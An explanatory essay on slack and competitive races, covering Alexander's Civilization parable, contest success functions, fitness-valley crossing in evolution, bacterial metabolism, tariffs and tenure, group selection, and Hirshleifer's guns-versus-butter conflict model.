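# Slack and Races: Why Competitors Who Cannot Wait for Delayed Payoffs Lose to Rivals Who Can

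## What slack is and what it has to do with races

Slack is whatever lets a competitor survive a period of being weaker than its rivals, such as spare resources, spare time or safety from attack. It matters in races because many good investments take a long time to produce a gain. A state that builds workshops instead of weapons, or a firm that puts its profits into research, is at first worse off than if it had not invested. A competitor with slack can survive until the gain arrives. Without slack, it may be conquered, go bankrupt or die out first, so it tends to choose whatever helps now, even when it can see that the other choice is worth more. Writers have applied this reasoning to species, firms, states and, more recently, developers of artificial intelligence. Game theory and the economics of conflict provide the tools for making it exact.

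### Rome, China and the Aztecs

Scott Alexander's *Studies On Slack* (2020), an essay on the blog Slate Star Codex, explains slack through *Civilization*, a computer game in which each player founds an empire, researches technologies and fights the neighbours. A player can put everything into axes and attack at once, or can develop pottery, weaving and trade first and eventually field a larger and more modern army. If Rome attacks while China builds, Rome wins on a small map because its axemen arrive before China is strong enough, but on a large map China has time to prepare high walls and longbows and can easily defeat them.

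Alexander then adds a third player. Rome and China share the Old World and spend several ages fighting each other. The Aztecs have the New World to themselves and spend that time on cities and research. In 1492 they discover galleons, cross the ocean and crush two exhausted opponents who still fight with axes. Alexander imagines an option that makes a player 10% weaker next turn and 100% stronger ten turns later. The Aztecs can take it safely, but Rome and China "would probably have to pass", because a neighbour could exploit one weak turn.

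In this story, a player who waits for a delayed payoff loses to a close rival who takes the quick gain, but a continent whose inhabitants could wait beats one whose inhabitants could not. These results are consistent because the outcome depends on who fights whom, and when. The Aztecs never have to win a battle while they are 10% weaker, and by the time they meet Rome, the weak period is long over. A Roman player who copied the Aztec plan would face China while still weak.

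The ocean has to separate the Aztecs from their rivals until the investment matures, and then they have to be able to cross it. If the galleons had come on turn five, the Aztecs would have met their rivals after making the investment but before benefiting from it. If the galleons had never come, the Aztecs could not have used their strength against Rome. It helps the story a good deal that the Aztecs discover the ships, because they can then choose when contact begins.

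The claim about continents is the weaker of the two. The actual conquerors of the sixteenth century crossed the Atlantic in the opposite direction, from Europe, which was the continent with the wars. *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?* (2012) explains Europe's dominance in gunpowder technology, which originated in China, with a model of military competition in which competitors learn by doing. If states learn to fight better by fighting, then arming today is also an investment, and the choice between now and later is much less stark than in the game. Alexander calls his own historical speculation ungrounded, and he suspects that the winning continent will have had enough pressure to make its people want to innovate and enough slack to let them do it.

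### Slack, patience, wealth and a lead

Alexander took the word from Zvi Mowshowitz, whose 2017 essay defines slack as the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *another look at slack*, a later attempt to refine the definition, illustrates "binding" with the old quip about the law that forbids rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. The law constrains everyone but binds only the poor, because the rich would sleep at home anyway. A person can escape a binding constraint if it disappears, if spare resources reduce its effect, or if a way around it opens up.

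Mowshowitz was writing about people's lives, where the constraints are mostly time, money and other people's expectations. In a race, the constraint that matters is elimination, meaning permanent departure from the contest. A competitor therefore has slack to the extent that it can be weaker for a time without being eliminated. An ocean between a competitor and its rivals gives it slack, and so does a full treasury if it can pay for a defence in time. Three other things are easily confused with slack.

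Patience depends on what a competitor wants. The Roman player may care only about the final turn of the game and still have to make axes on turn three, because otherwise China would conquer Rome on turn four. Someone who watches only the moves could easily mistake this patient player for a short-sighted one. An impatient Aztec player may be completely safe and waste that safety.

Wealth is closer to slack, since the buffer is often money. But as *another look at slack* points out, extra resources add no slack unless they ease the constraint that binds hardest. Gold does little for a city that will fall before anyone can turn the gold into soldiers. The essay also observes that lifting a constraint can leave people with less slack, because they must now compete over something that used to be out of reach. Galleons, for example, free every player from the shoreline, so a civilization that was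 safe behind the ocean must then think about defence on every turn, like Rome.

A lead is the distance between the first competitor and the second. It can provide some slack: a player 20% stronger than its only rival can accept a 10% loss and remain ahead, though a player only 5% stronger would fall behind. But a player can have slack without a lead. The Aztecs could start the game as the weakest of the three players and still have more slack than either of the others.

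### Why the neighbours arm

Rome and China would both do better if neither spent the early ages making axes. Game theory explains why they make them anyway. In the table below, each player chooses once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists Rome's payoff first and China's second, and only the ranking of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| | China builds | China arms |
|---|---|---|
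| **Rome builds** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Rome arms** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China builds, Rome gets 3 by building and 4 by arming, since an armed Rome can take the whole Old World. If China arms, Rome gets 0 by building and 1 by arming. Arming is better for Rome whatever China does, which makes it a dominant strategy. China faces the same payoffs, so both arm and each gets 1. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its own choice while the other's stays the same. Both would prefer the outcome where both build and each gets 3, but that is not an equilibrium, because either player could then gain by arming. A game with this structure is called a prisoner's dilemma.

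In Alexander's four-player version, each continent has two civilizations. A skilful Rome writes to China that if the Old World fights while the New World builds, the New World will win, so the two of them should sign a peace treaty and build. Rome is right, and China may well agree. The threat from overseas makes mutual arming worse, perhaps worth 0.5 each instead of 1. But as long as building next to an armed neighbour is worse still, arming remains the better reply to either choice. The treaty therefore needs a way to punish whoever breaks it. Elsewhere in the essay, Alexander makes the same point about companies and countries, which enforce common rules by firing or jailing members who ignore them.

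Distance solves the problem that the treaty could not. If Rome and China are at opposite ends of a very large map, an army of axemen arrives too late and loses. An attacker who meets a builder might now get 0, and the builder 4. Against a builder, building then earns 3 and arming earns 0. Against an attacker, building earns 4 and arming earns 1. Building is now the dominant strategy, although neither player has become wiser or more trusting. This perhaps shows most clearly how slack differs from patience, because the players want the same things as before and only the consequence of being temporarily weak has changed.

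### How much a small disadvantage costs

The payoff table assumes that an unarmed neighbour simply loses. Alexander's option is milder, since it leaves the player only 10% weaker, and whether a rival can exploit a gap of that size depends on the kind of contest. Economists describe this with a contest success function, a formula that turns the competitors' efforts or strengths into their chances of winning. For two sides the most common version is

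p₁ = x₁ᵐ / (x₁ᵐ + x₂ᵐ)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two sides' efforts or strengths, p₁ is the first side's chance of winning, and m is the decisiveness of the contest. Dividing one side's chance by the other's gives a simpler expression, p₁/p₂ = (x₁/x₂)ᵐ. The odds are the ratio of strengths raised to the power m, so equal sides always have an even chance, and a large m magnifies any inequality. The next table gives the chance of winning a single fight for a side with 0.9 of its rival's strength, and for a side with twice its rival's strength.

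| Decisiveness (m) | 0.9 of the rival's strength | Twice the rival's strength |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 59% |
| 1 | 47% | 67% |
| 3 | 42% | 89% |
| 10 | 26% | 99.9% |

At m = 1, the weaker side's chance of winning falls by less than three percentage points, so Rome seems to have little reason to refuse Alexander's option. At m = 10, the odds fall to 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35 to 1, and the same small weakness lowers the chance of winning by 24 points. For small gaps between nearly equal sides, the loss is about a quarter of m times the gap, which gives 2.5 points at m = 1 and 25 at m = 10. Whether Rome would "probably have to pass" therefore depends on m as much as on geography. High decisiveness makes waiting more dangerous, but it also increases the reward, because the eventual doubling then brings near certainty of winning instead of a two-in-three chance.

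A player who starts 20% ahead also takes a risk by giving up a tenth of its strength for a long-term project. It stays ahead by 8%, but it is less likely to win a fight in the meantime. At m = 1 its chance of winning falls only from 55% to 52%, but at m = 10 it falls from 86% to 68%.

The parameter m roughly measures how little luck there is. *Contest functions* (Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, 2013), a survey of these formulas, describes a derivation in which each side's performance is its effort multiplied by a random factor, and the better performance wins. As m approaches zero, the contest becomes a lottery that ignores effort. As m grows without limit, the stronger side wins every time, however slight its advantage. Luck can therefore partly substitute for an ocean, because it lets the weaker side survive. Alexander's opening parable about eyeless animals that evolve eyes relies on this effect.

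War may be a harsh case. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, Jack Hirshleifer (1989) noted that a force makes an enormous military gain when it goes from slightly smaller than the enemy's to slightly larger. *The Macrotechnology of Conflict* (Hirshleifer, 2000) adds that success leads to more success in the long run, so one side is likely to end up dominant unless decisiveness is fairly low.

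The ratio formula has no room for refuges, however. A side that makes no effort wins nothing if its opponent makes any effort at all. In the 1989 article Hirshleifer set beside it a formula that uses the difference between the two efforts:

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(k(x₂ − x₁)))

Here k has the same role as m. An undefended side still has some chance of winning. Hirshleifer thought this form suited contests with sanctuaries, poor information, and victors who tire or lose interest, while the ratio form suited conditions closer to an open battlefield with full information.

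Whether peace can last depends on the formula. Suppose two sides compete for a prize worth 100, and each unit of effort costs 1. Under the ratio formula, total disarmament is never an equilibrium, because the smallest effort against an unarmed opponent raises the chance of winning from 50% to 100%. With m = 1, each side ends up spending 25, and they split the prize evenly, as they would have done with no arms. Under the difference formula with k = 0.04, the first unit of effort raises the chance of winning by only about one percentage point. That is worth 1 and costs 1, so neither side has a reason to start, and each keeps the full 50. The refuge allows disarmament in the same way the large map allowed building, by limiting what a rival can gain from somebody else's weakness.

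Estimating m for a real contest is hard. Jia and colleagues found only a few studies that estimate these functions from data, and they give two reasons. Researchers can seldom observe effort directly, so they use substitutes such as troop numbers or casualties, and a side that is clearly winning or losing often changes its effort partway through.

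## How a delayed payoff is lost before it arrives

The following example uses invented numbers to illustrate Alexander's option of a small weakness now for a large gain later. In each turn, a competitor has to fight an opponent of strength 1 with probability q, and a defeat eliminates it. The ratio form of the contest success function converts strengths into chances of winning. A competitor that does not invest keeps a strength of 1 and wins half its fights. An investor has a strength of 0.9 for the first ten turns and 2 after that.

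A competitor that wins a fight with probability p gets through a turn with probability 1 − q(1 − p), since only a fight followed by a defeat can eliminate it. To last ten turns it has to get through every one of them, so its chance is that number raised to the tenth power. If p_w is the investor's chance of winning while it is weak, then its chance of lasting ten turns, divided by the non-investor's, is

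relative survival = [(1 − q(1 − p_w)) / (1 − q/2)]¹⁰

The value of p_w is 47% at m = 1 and 26% at m = 10. Once the investor reaches strength 2, it wins two fights in three at m = 1 and nearly all of them at m = 10, so each later fight multiplies its relative survival by 1.33 or by almost 2. The investment becomes a net gain once relative survival rises above 1. The last column gives the longest period of weakness that a single later fight would make up for.

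| Chance of a fight (q) | Decisiveness (m) | Non-investor lasts ten turns | Investor lasts ten turns | Relative survival | Later fights needed | Longest wait one fight repays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 78% | 77% | 0.99 | 1 | 213 turns |
| 0.05 | 10 | 78% | 69% | 0.88 | 1 | 55 turns |
| 1 | 1 | 0.098% | 0.057% | 0.58 | 2 | 5 turns |
| 1 | 10 | 0.098% | 0.00013% | 0.0014 | 10 | 1 turn |

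The longer a payoff is delayed, the more the investor's small disadvantage in each turn compounds. With a fight every turn and m = 1, the investor is only 5% less likely than the non-investor to survive any given turn, but 42% less likely to survive ten turns. The economist Robin Hanson similarly writes in *Long Views Are Competitive* that a firm with slightly high production costs can be fairly sure of surviving the next year, but is less likely to stay profitable for decades.

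Decisiveness matters most when fights are frequent. Raising m from 1 to 10 lowers the investor's relative survival from 0.99 to 0.88 in the quiet world and from 0.58 to almost nothing in the violent one. Suppose a million investors and a million non-investors start in the violent world at m = 10. After ten turns, about 977 non-investors and one investor remain. That investor is now nearly unbeatable, and after ten more fights only about one non-investor is likely to remain. This is a weak argument for investing, because only one of the million investors survived long enough to benefit.

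The effect of how often fights happen is a little more complicated, because if fights stay rare after the investor has become strong, it has few occasions to use its strength. If we count turns instead of fights, the investor at m = 1 catches up with the non-investor after two turns whether q is 0.05 or 1, because frequent fighting increases both the losses from being weak and the gains from being strong. At m = 10, it catches up after five turns when q is 0.05 and after ten when q is 1. An investor would do best with ten quiet turns followed by a war, which is roughly what the Aztecs' ocean and galleons give them.

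The example favors the investor in several ways. Its opponents never grow, so once the payoff arrives it always fights at strength 2 against strength 1. If they doubled too, the investor would have gone through its weak period only to get an even chance of winning. The payoff is also certain and arrives on time. A non-investor gains nothing by winning, although a real conqueror might take its victim's land and be stronger in the next fight. Perhaps most importantly, both competitors face the same q, whereas real rivals can choose when to attack. If the investor's visible weakness raises its own q from 0.05 to 0.2, its relative survival at m = 10 drops from 0.88 to 0.26. However, the example also disadvantages the investor by making every defeat final, when many real losers retreat, borrow or rebuild.

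### Crossing a fitness valley

The same problem arises in natural selection, where nobody is making choices. Alexander's essay on Slate Star Codex opens with a planet of eyeless animals. An eye there needs three parts, which have to evolve in order and are useless until all three are present. Each part requires the animal to eat 1% more food. (On Earth, scientists believe that each early step towards an eye had some benefit of its own.) Under perfectly intense competition, animals with Eye Part 1 always die out because their eyeless neighbours are slightly fitter. Under weaker competition, a few survive by luck long enough to have a descendant with Eye Part 2. Without any competition, eyes would not spread either, because nothing would favour the animals that had them.

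Biologists describe this with a fitness landscape, a map on which height represents reproductive success. A population on a low hill can reach a higher one only by crossing the valley between them, where every intermediate form does worse than its ancestors. In a 1931 paper on population genetics, the American geneticist Sewall Wright argued for a "shifting balance" theory of evolution, according to Genes to Genomes, the blog of the Genetics Society of America. In this theory, chance moves a small local population into the valley, selection takes it up the far side, and the improvement then spreads to the whole species.

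Chance can do this because small populations are noisy. Most new mutations disappear within a few generations, but sometimes the descendants of a single carrier replace everyone else, which geneticists call fixation. The standard formula for the probability of this appears in a study by Ochs and Desai (2014), *The competition between simple and complex evolutionary trajectories in asexual populations*:

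π = (1 − e^(−2s)) / (1 − e^(−2Ns))

A mutation that lowers fitness by 1% has a 9% chance of fixation in a population of 10, nearly the same as the 10% chance for a neutral mutation, which has no effect on fitness. In a population of 100, the chance is 0.3%, about a third of the chance for a neutral mutation. In a population of 1,000, it is about one in 24 billion. *Accessibility percolation in random fitness landscapes* (2019) puts the limit of this route where the population size multiplied by the reduction in fitness is about 1, which for a 1% reduction means about 100 individuals.

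Large populations have another way across. A minority with the costly first mutation can linger for a while, and if the second mutation turns up in that minority before it dies out, the improved form can take over directly. The majority never enters the valley. *Crossing a fitness valley as a metastable transition in a stochastic population model* (2018) credits the name for this, stochastic tunnelling, to Iwasa and co-authors. For asexual organisms, whose offspring are copies of one parent, Ochs and Desai take the chance that one such minority succeeds from Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), *The Rate at Which Asexual Populations Cross Fitness Valleys*:

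p = −δ + √(δ² + 4μs)

In this formula δ is the disadvantage of the intermediate step, μ the rate of the second mutation and s the advantage of having both mutations. When the disadvantage is substantial, p is close to 2μs/δ, so doubling the disadvantage halves the chance of success. With one pair of values from Ochs and Desai's simulations, μ = 0.00005 and s = 0.07, each new minority has a 0.37% chance of success if the intermediate step carries no disadvantage and a 0.07% chance if the disadvantage is 1%. With a 1% disadvantage, a successful minority lasts about 100 generations before the second mutation occurs. In a population of 10,000, where the first mutation occurs at the same rate as the second, a successful minority would appear about once in 3,000 generations. That is slow, but it would take more or less forever for a whole population of that size to drift into the valley.

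Ochs and Desai then add a competing mutation that is useful immediately. Their population can evolve the quick gain or cross the valley to a larger one, and whichever form takes over excludes the other. In small populations the quick gain sets a time limit, because the descendants of a successful carrier soon replace everyone on whom the longer route depended. They calculated the chance of crossing and compared it with simulations, with 1,000 trials for each set of values. Populations of intermediate size were the most likely to end up with the quick gain. Small ones sometimes crossed the valley by drift, and in very large ones the immediately useful mutation took long enough to spread that the double mutation could arise too.

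This complicates the lesson of the eyeless animals, because a very large population can cross a valley while selection remains fully in force. Only a small part of the population is exposed to the disadvantage, and if that minority dies out, another can try. Alexander's 10% option doesn't allow this, because it weakens the whole player. A state or firm that can run the long project with a small fraction of its resources is in a better position than one that has to commit everything.

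A large population helps less when several harmful steps come in a row, as with the three Eye Parts. Ochs and Desai find that in a very large population, where carriers of each harmful mutation are always present in small numbers, each extra step multiplies the size of the group in which the next mutation can occur by μ/δ, which with the values above makes it 200 times smaller. In *The rate of fitness-valley crossing in sexual populations*, Weissman, Feldman and Fisher (2010) found that a little mixing of genes between parents speeds the crossing up. But if mixing is frequent and each mutation is harmful on its own, the time needed grows exponentially with population size, so a large population in effect never acquires the combination.

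Most of these models also hold population size constant. The 2018 paper on metastable transitions criticises this as very restrictive because it ignores how long the population will last. This is a large omission for the subject of slack, because a population that has drifted into the valley may be a poor competitor for thousands of generations, yet in these models it cannot die out.

### Why the valley needs walls and a gate

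Dividing a large population into small groups can help it cross a fitness valley, because a costly mutation is more likely to spread by chance through a small group, and having many groups gives more chances for this to happen. Bitbol and Schwab (2013), in *Quantifying the role of population subdivision in evolution on rugged fitness landscapes*, modelled identical groups of asexual organisms that occasionally exchange individuals. Migration has to be rare enough that newcomers do not swamp a group while it carries the costly intermediate mutation, but frequent enough for the final improvement to spread once one group has found it. With seven groups and a suitable rate of migration, the divided population crossed the valley 3.47 times as fast as an undivided population of the same total size.

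The benefit appears only if each group is small enough to drift through the valley as a whole. If the groups are already large enough to tunnel, dividing the population helps little. Bitbol and Schwab also considered 100 groups of 50,000 *E. coli* bacteria. For a valley of the most favourable depth, dividing the population would speed up the crossing by a factor of roughly 270 to 290. But the crossing would still be slow by laboratory standards. Even if the intermediate step did not reduce fitness, the fastest group would need about 130 million cell divisions.

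It is unclear whether much of evolution has happened this way. Coyne, Barton and Turelli (1997), in *A Critique of Sewall Wright's Shifting Balance Theory of Evolution*, accepted that populations can sometimes move between peaks as Wright proposed, but argued that they often don't need random drift to do so. They had more serious doubts about the last stage, in which the successful combination spreads to the whole species. A migrant from the new peak who mates with the locals may have offspring with only part of that combination, and these fall back into the valley. Improvements that arose in different places are also hard to assemble into one complex adaptation.

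Several biologists defended Wright, and Coyne and colleagues (2000) answered that artificial-selection experiments had not shown a greater response in subdivided populations than in large ones under ordinary selection. They thought it unreasonable to treat the shifting balance as an important explanation of adaptations. According to Bitbol and Schwab, divided populations adapted faster in some later experiments but not in others. The mathematics supports the claim that partial isolation can help a population reach a delayed payoff, but it gives much less support to the claim that this is how populations in nature usually reach one.

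### When a rival eats the savings

A delayed payoff can also be lost while the investor is still alive, because somebody else collects it. Cells, for example, get energy from sugar by making ATP, the molecule that powers most of their work, and they can generally make it quickly or economically but not both. *Cooperation and competition in the evolution of ATP-producing pathways* (Pfeiffer, Schuster and Bonhoeffer, 2001) uses simulations and biochemical observations to show how cells that make ATP fast and wastefully can gain an advantage over economical ones when they share a food supply.

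Kreft and Bonhoeffer (2005), in *The evolution of groups of cooperating bacteria*, report that respiration yields 32 ATP from each molecule of glucose, while fermentation yields only 2 but has a maximum rate of consumption 100 times higher. With plenty of glucose, a fermenting cell therefore makes ATP about six times as fast as a respiring one, but gets a sixteenth as much from each molecule. The respiring cell is in effect saving sugar for later. If the cells share the sugar, a fermenting neighbour eats what the respiring cell saved, grows faster and leaves more descendants to compete for the remainder. The cells would get more energy in total if they all respired, so their situation has the same structure as Rome and China's decision to arm.

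This result changes if cells hardly move after dividing. Relatives then stay together, so an economical cell's leftover sugar goes mostly to other economical cells. Pfeiffer and colleagues found that economical use can evolve in models with these conditions. They suggest that the advantage of respiration may even have helped single cells evolve into multicellular organisms, in which all the cells share one interest.

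The protection is never complete, because fast-growing cells can arise by mutation inside the cluster or move in from outside, and then use the food their slower neighbours leave. Kreft and Bonhoeffer argue that clusters therefore have to break up from time to time into single cells, each of which founds a new cluster of near-identical descendants. In a biofilm (a layer of bacteria on a surface), fast-growing clusters also take a larger share of the sugar than economical clusters next to them, because sugar flows towards the cells that consume it fastest.

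Experimenters have imitated extreme isolation by giving each cell its own droplet and supply of sugar. They let the cells grow until the food is gone, mix the contents of all the droplets, and start again with one cell per droplet. The cell that leaves the most descendants in its droplet will have descendants in the most droplets in the next round, and growing faster no longer lets a cell take food from others. In an earlier study, the bacterium *Lactococcus lactis* shifted to a slower, more efficient metabolism under these conditions, as the theory predicts.

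*Selection for Cell Yield Does Not Reduce Overflow Metabolism in Escherichia coli* (Rabbers, Gottstein and colleagues, 2021) describes the same approach with *E. coli*. After 53 rounds, the bacteria still turned glucose into acetate, a seemingly wasteful habit. The strain examined most closely had evolved smaller cells and grew 39% faster on glucose than its ancestor. The habit seems to have persisted because *E. coli* can consume the acetate after the glucose runs out, whereas *L. lactis* cannot consume its own by-product. Much of the apparent waste was therefore food for later, and a cell with its own droplet could grow fast and still have the acetate to itself.

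In yeast, too, the outcome depends on conditions. *Resource competition and social conflict in experimental populations of yeast* reports that selfish and cooperative strains sometimes coexisted and one sometimes drove out the other, depending on how the environment varied in space and time. *Niche-driven evolution of metabolic and life-history strategies in natural and domesticated populations* found no trade-off between speed and economy in a medium with 15% glucose, although researchers commonly find one when glucose is scarce. It therefore makes sense to check that the quick strategy gives something up before concluding that short-sighted competitors will displace patient ones.

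### Tariffs and tenure

A droplet protects its occupant without making it any stronger, and human institutions can do the same. Alexander's example is the Japanese car industry, though he invites corrections to his account. He says post-war Japan saw that its car makers could not compete with established Western ones, so it placed high tariffs on foreign cars. The tariffs gave Toyota and others time to build mediocre cars while they worked out a more efficient way of making them. Eventually they exported cars that American buyers preferred despite American tariffs. After losing customers for decades, the American companies adopted some of the Japanese methods.

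For this to work, Japan's tariffs had to be high enough to keep out better foreign carmakers, and America's had to be low enough to let Toyota in once its cars were better. America's low tariffs correspond to the migration that spreads a successful mutation. If every country had protected its own industry completely, Toyota's methods might never have spread beyond Japan. The slack presumably meant higher prices or worse cars for Japanese buyers in the meantime.

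Tenure, which makes an academic very hard to dismiss, protects a person in much the same way. Alexander imagines one researcher who writes fashionable papers that nobody will remember, and another who begins a three-part programme that yields nothing publishable until the third part, which leads to a breakthrough. If the university reviews the post every year, the first researcher has five papers to show and the second has half of Part 1. Tenure removes that review. Some funders have also tried to relax the competition for grants, by choosing proposals by lottery or accepting applications that take half an hour to write.

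Protection from competition doesn't make anybody invest. In the comments on Alexander's essay, a reader called phi objects that a completely selfish researcher with a guaranteed job would spend the time on video games, and one with a moderately secure job would publish just enough to keep it. Only a researcher who already wants to do important work would use the extra freedom to do it. The objection seems right, and companies and professors differ from the eyeless animals in this respect. Mutations occur whether or not competition is intense, and weak competition merely stops removing them. But a protected company or professor has to decide to start a long project, and protection removes one of the reasons to act. Alexander thinks research does best with some competition as well as some slack.

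### Whether competition between groups protects slack

Somebody has to set the tariff or grant the tenure, and the competitors themselves have little reason to. Alexander calls slack a group selection problem. A species whose members competed less intensely might evolve eyes and flourish, but any individual that competes less intensely loses to its neighbours. He imagines a planet where an occasional solar flare kills every animal without a magnetic shield. Animals with shields need 1% more energy, so unshielded animals take over in the long intervals between flares, and the next flare kills them.

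If the shield reduces an animal's number of offspring by 1%, the ratio of shielded to unshielded animals halves about every 69 generations. A population that starts with equal numbers of each has about one shielded animal for every 23,000 unshielded ones after 1,000 generations. The benefit that shields would eventually bring to the whole species does not slow this decline.

Alexander's solution is a contest on two levels. Groups compete with one another, and each group has rules that its members must follow but that can change. Foxes have no such shared rules, so they keep breeding until they run out of rabbits. His model for the two-level contest is the body. A cell that divides without limit does well against its neighbours for a while, but all the cells in a body start with the same genes, and bodies have evolved immune systems and self-destruct mechanisms that suppress such cells. He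 expects human groups to arrive at good rules by a comparable process. Universities compete for fame, so if tenure produces better research than constant review, universities with tenure should do better and others should copy them.

The standard objection in biology is that selection within a group acts in every generation, while selection between groups acts only when whole groups die out, split or send out colonists. For the shields to survive, these events would have to happen often enough to offset a halving every 69 generations, and immigrants would have to be rare enough not to bring the unshielded type back in. The groups must also differ from one another, which is more likely when very few individuals found each new group. The bacterial clusters that break up into single cells are an extreme case.

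Selection between groups can work under favourable conditions, and the experiment that Alexander cites against it is less discouraging than he suggests. In his account, scientists rewarded groups of insects for staying small, hoping that the insects would have fewer young, but they became cannibals. Michael Wade's original experiment, published in 1976, used flour beetles. Some of the groups selected for small size did become more cannibalistic, but others matured more slowly or were less fertile, so group selection produced restraint in some groups as well as unwanted cannibalism in others.

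The argument is harder to apply to human institutions. Universities rarely close, and many are centuries older than their tenure rules, so tenure mostly didn't spread through the survival of the universities that had it. Imitation could take the place of survival, but people would have to see which rule caused which success, and they may copy a famous university's rules just because it is famous. Academics also had their own reasons to demand secure jobs. Alexander acknowledges the difficulty, saying that his prediction of superbly designed research incentives seems a bit optimistic and that resistance to change and other familiar obstacles must be at work.

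The ten-turn example also raises a difficulty for the two-level argument. A group that gives its members slack gives something up now for a later benefit, and it is competing with other groups in the meantime. The benefit has time to arrive if the groups clash rarely, but if they clash constantly and decisively, a group that shelters its members may lose before the sheltered work is finished. A university that protects long projects publishes less while they are under way, and if its funders compare it with its rivals every year, it may have to abandon the rule before the first breakthrough.

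## Guns or butter: dividing resources between fighting and producing

The investor in the ten-turn example was weaker by a fixed 10%. A real state can usually choose how much of its budget to spend on weapons, and therefore how weak to be, while its neighbour makes the same choice. Hirshleifer's *The Dark Side of the Force* treats this as a choice between two ways of making a living. One can produce useful things, or take what others have produced and guard one's own. The second way need not be violent, and his examples include strikes, lawsuits and back-biting for a promotion.

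Economists use "guns" for whatever a competitor spends on winning a conflict and "butter" for whatever people want for its own sake. The economist Trygve Haavelmo modeled the choice between them in 1954. According to Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2007), in *Economics of Conflict*, his model had no discernible impact, and research on the subject grew only decades later, largely through Hirshleifer and Herschel Grossman.

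### The model step by step

Two countries each start with an amount of resources R, which stands for labour, land and everything else they can put to work. A unit of resources makes either one gun or β units of butter, so β measures how productive the country is. Each country i therefore faces the constraint

Rᵢ = Gᵢ + Bᵢ/βᵢ

where G is its guns and B its butter. Butter is what remains after guns: Bᵢ = βᵢ(Rᵢ − Gᵢ). To keep the arithmetic simple, let β be 1 for both countries until productivity becomes the subject.

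The countries choose their guns at the same time and then fight once. The ratio form of the contest success function gives their chances, with guns as the strengths, and the winner takes all the butter that both have made. Neither country cares about guns or victory except as a way to get butter. Both are also risk-neutral, which means that they value an even chance of 100 as much as a certain 50. Country 1 then chooses its guns to maximise

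V₁ = p₁ × (B₁ + B₂)

In the earlier example, two sides competed for a prize that was worth 100 however much they spent. Here, every gun makes the prize smaller. In his 1989 article on success functions, Hirshleifer complained that research on lobbying and similar contests generally left out this effect by not considering what else the contestants could have done with their resources.

Country 1 should keep adding guns until one more would cost as much as it brings in. An extra gun raises its chance of winning by m p₁p₂/G₁, and the gain is that increase multiplied by the total butter B. The cost is one unit of butter, but country 1 misses it only if it wins, so the expected cost is p₁. Setting the two equal gives the first-order condition:

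(m p₁p₂/G₁) × B = p₁, or more simply G₁ = m p₂B

Country 2 has the same condition with the labels exchanged. If the countries have equal resources, they choose equal guns, each has an even chance, and total butter is 2(R − G). The condition becomes G = m(R − G), so

G = mR/(1 + m)

At m = 1, two countries with 100 units of resources each spend 50 on guns. Together they produce 100 units of butter, and each expects to get 50, although each could have had 100 if its property were safe. At m = 10, each spends 91 on guns and expects 9 units of butter. An extra gun is worth more to both sides when the contest is more decisive, so both spend more on guns and neither improves its chances.

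In this model, half of everything is lost even though the fighting itself destroys nothing. The loss is this large partly because the model assumes that all butter can be captured, so it is not an estimate for any real country. However, Skaperdas and Vaidya (2025) argue in *Guns, Lawyers, and Markets* that the real costs of conflict considerably exceed the usual estimates of deadweight costs, the value lost when, for example, a tax or a monopoly prevents worthwhile trades.

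### Why neither country can cut back alone

Suppose country 2 keeps its 50 guns while country 1 considers a different number. Both have resources of 100, and m is 1.

| Country 1's guns | Its chance of winning | Total butter | Country 1 expects | Country 2 expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| 25 | 33% | 125 | 42 | 83 |
| 40 | 44% | 110 | 49 | 61 |
| 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50 |
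| 60 | 55% | 90 | 49 | 41 |

If country 1 cuts its guns from 50 to 40, its expected butter falls by only about 1, but its neighbour's rises by 11, so the extra butter it produces mainly benefits the neighbour. A large cut leaves country 1 much worse off, and if it disarms completely, the neighbour gets all the butter.

If both countries cut to 25 guns, each expects 75 units of butter, 50% more than before. But against a neighbour with 25 guns, a country does best with about 46. If it secretly rearms to that level, it can expect 84 units of butter, and its partner is left with an expected 46, less than if there had been no agreement. When one side cuts 25 guns, the other's best reply is to cut only about 4.

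These results don't require the countries to fight. They can divide the butter peacefully in proportion to their chances of winning, so that each gets for certain what it would have expected from fighting. If war would destroy a fifth of the butter, two equal countries at m = 1 would each expect 40 from fighting but get 50 from dividing it. Each still makes 50 guns, because the guns determine the shares. Skaperdas (1992), in *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights*, also found that a single encounter need not end in conflict, and that one side can dominate the other even when they cooperate.

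A peaceful settlement can even increase arming. Skaperdas (2005), in *Anarchy*, considers two countries that contest a fixed resource, part of which a war would destroy. With a resource of 100, a loss of 20 in a war, and m = 1, each country makes 20 guns if it expects to fight and 25 if it expects to divide the resource by strength, since there is more to divide. Both are still better off settling. If they split the 20 saved by avoiding war equally, whatever their strength, each makes only 20 guns. A norm that gives less weight to threats can therefore save resources without a higher authority to enforce it, provided both sides expect to follow it.

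### When one country is richer

Let country 1 have resources of 100 and country 2 only 60, still with equal productivity and m = 1. Both buy 40 guns, so they have even chances of winning despite the difference in wealth. They produce 60 and 20 units of butter, 80 in total, so each expects 40. The guns take up 40% of the richer country's budget and 67% of the poorer one's.

The reason is that country 1's own resources enter the condition G₁ = m p₂B only through the total amount of butter, B. All the butter goes into one pool, and most of it comes from the richer country. Making another gun takes one unit out of that pool, whichever country makes it, and if the two arsenals are equal, it raises the maker's chance of winning by the same amount. The two countries therefore face the same trade-off as long as each has enough resources to make the guns it wants.

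In general, each country spends m/(1 + m) times the average of their resources on guns, provided the poorer country has more than m/(2 + m) of the richer one's resources. When m = 1, that threshold is a third. A country with 20 units against its neighbour's 100 is below the threshold. It would like 30 guns but can make only 20, so it puts everything into guns and produces no butter. The richer country's best reply is about 29 guns, which gives it a 59% chance of winning. It expects about 42 of the 71 units of butter, and its neighbour expects about 29.

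Hirshleifer (1991) named this pattern in *The Paradox of Power*. Although people might expect the strong to grow stronger in a power struggle, poorer contenders often improve their relative position because they have good reason to put a larger share of their resources into fighting. With resources of 100 and 60, the initial advantage disappears, which he called the strong form of the paradox. With 100 and 20, a five-to-one advantage shrinks to less than one and a half to one, which is the weak form. In that case, the poorer country even ends up with more than the 20 it could produce if a court protected everyone's property. At m = 1, this happens whenever the poorer side has less than a third of the richer side's resources.

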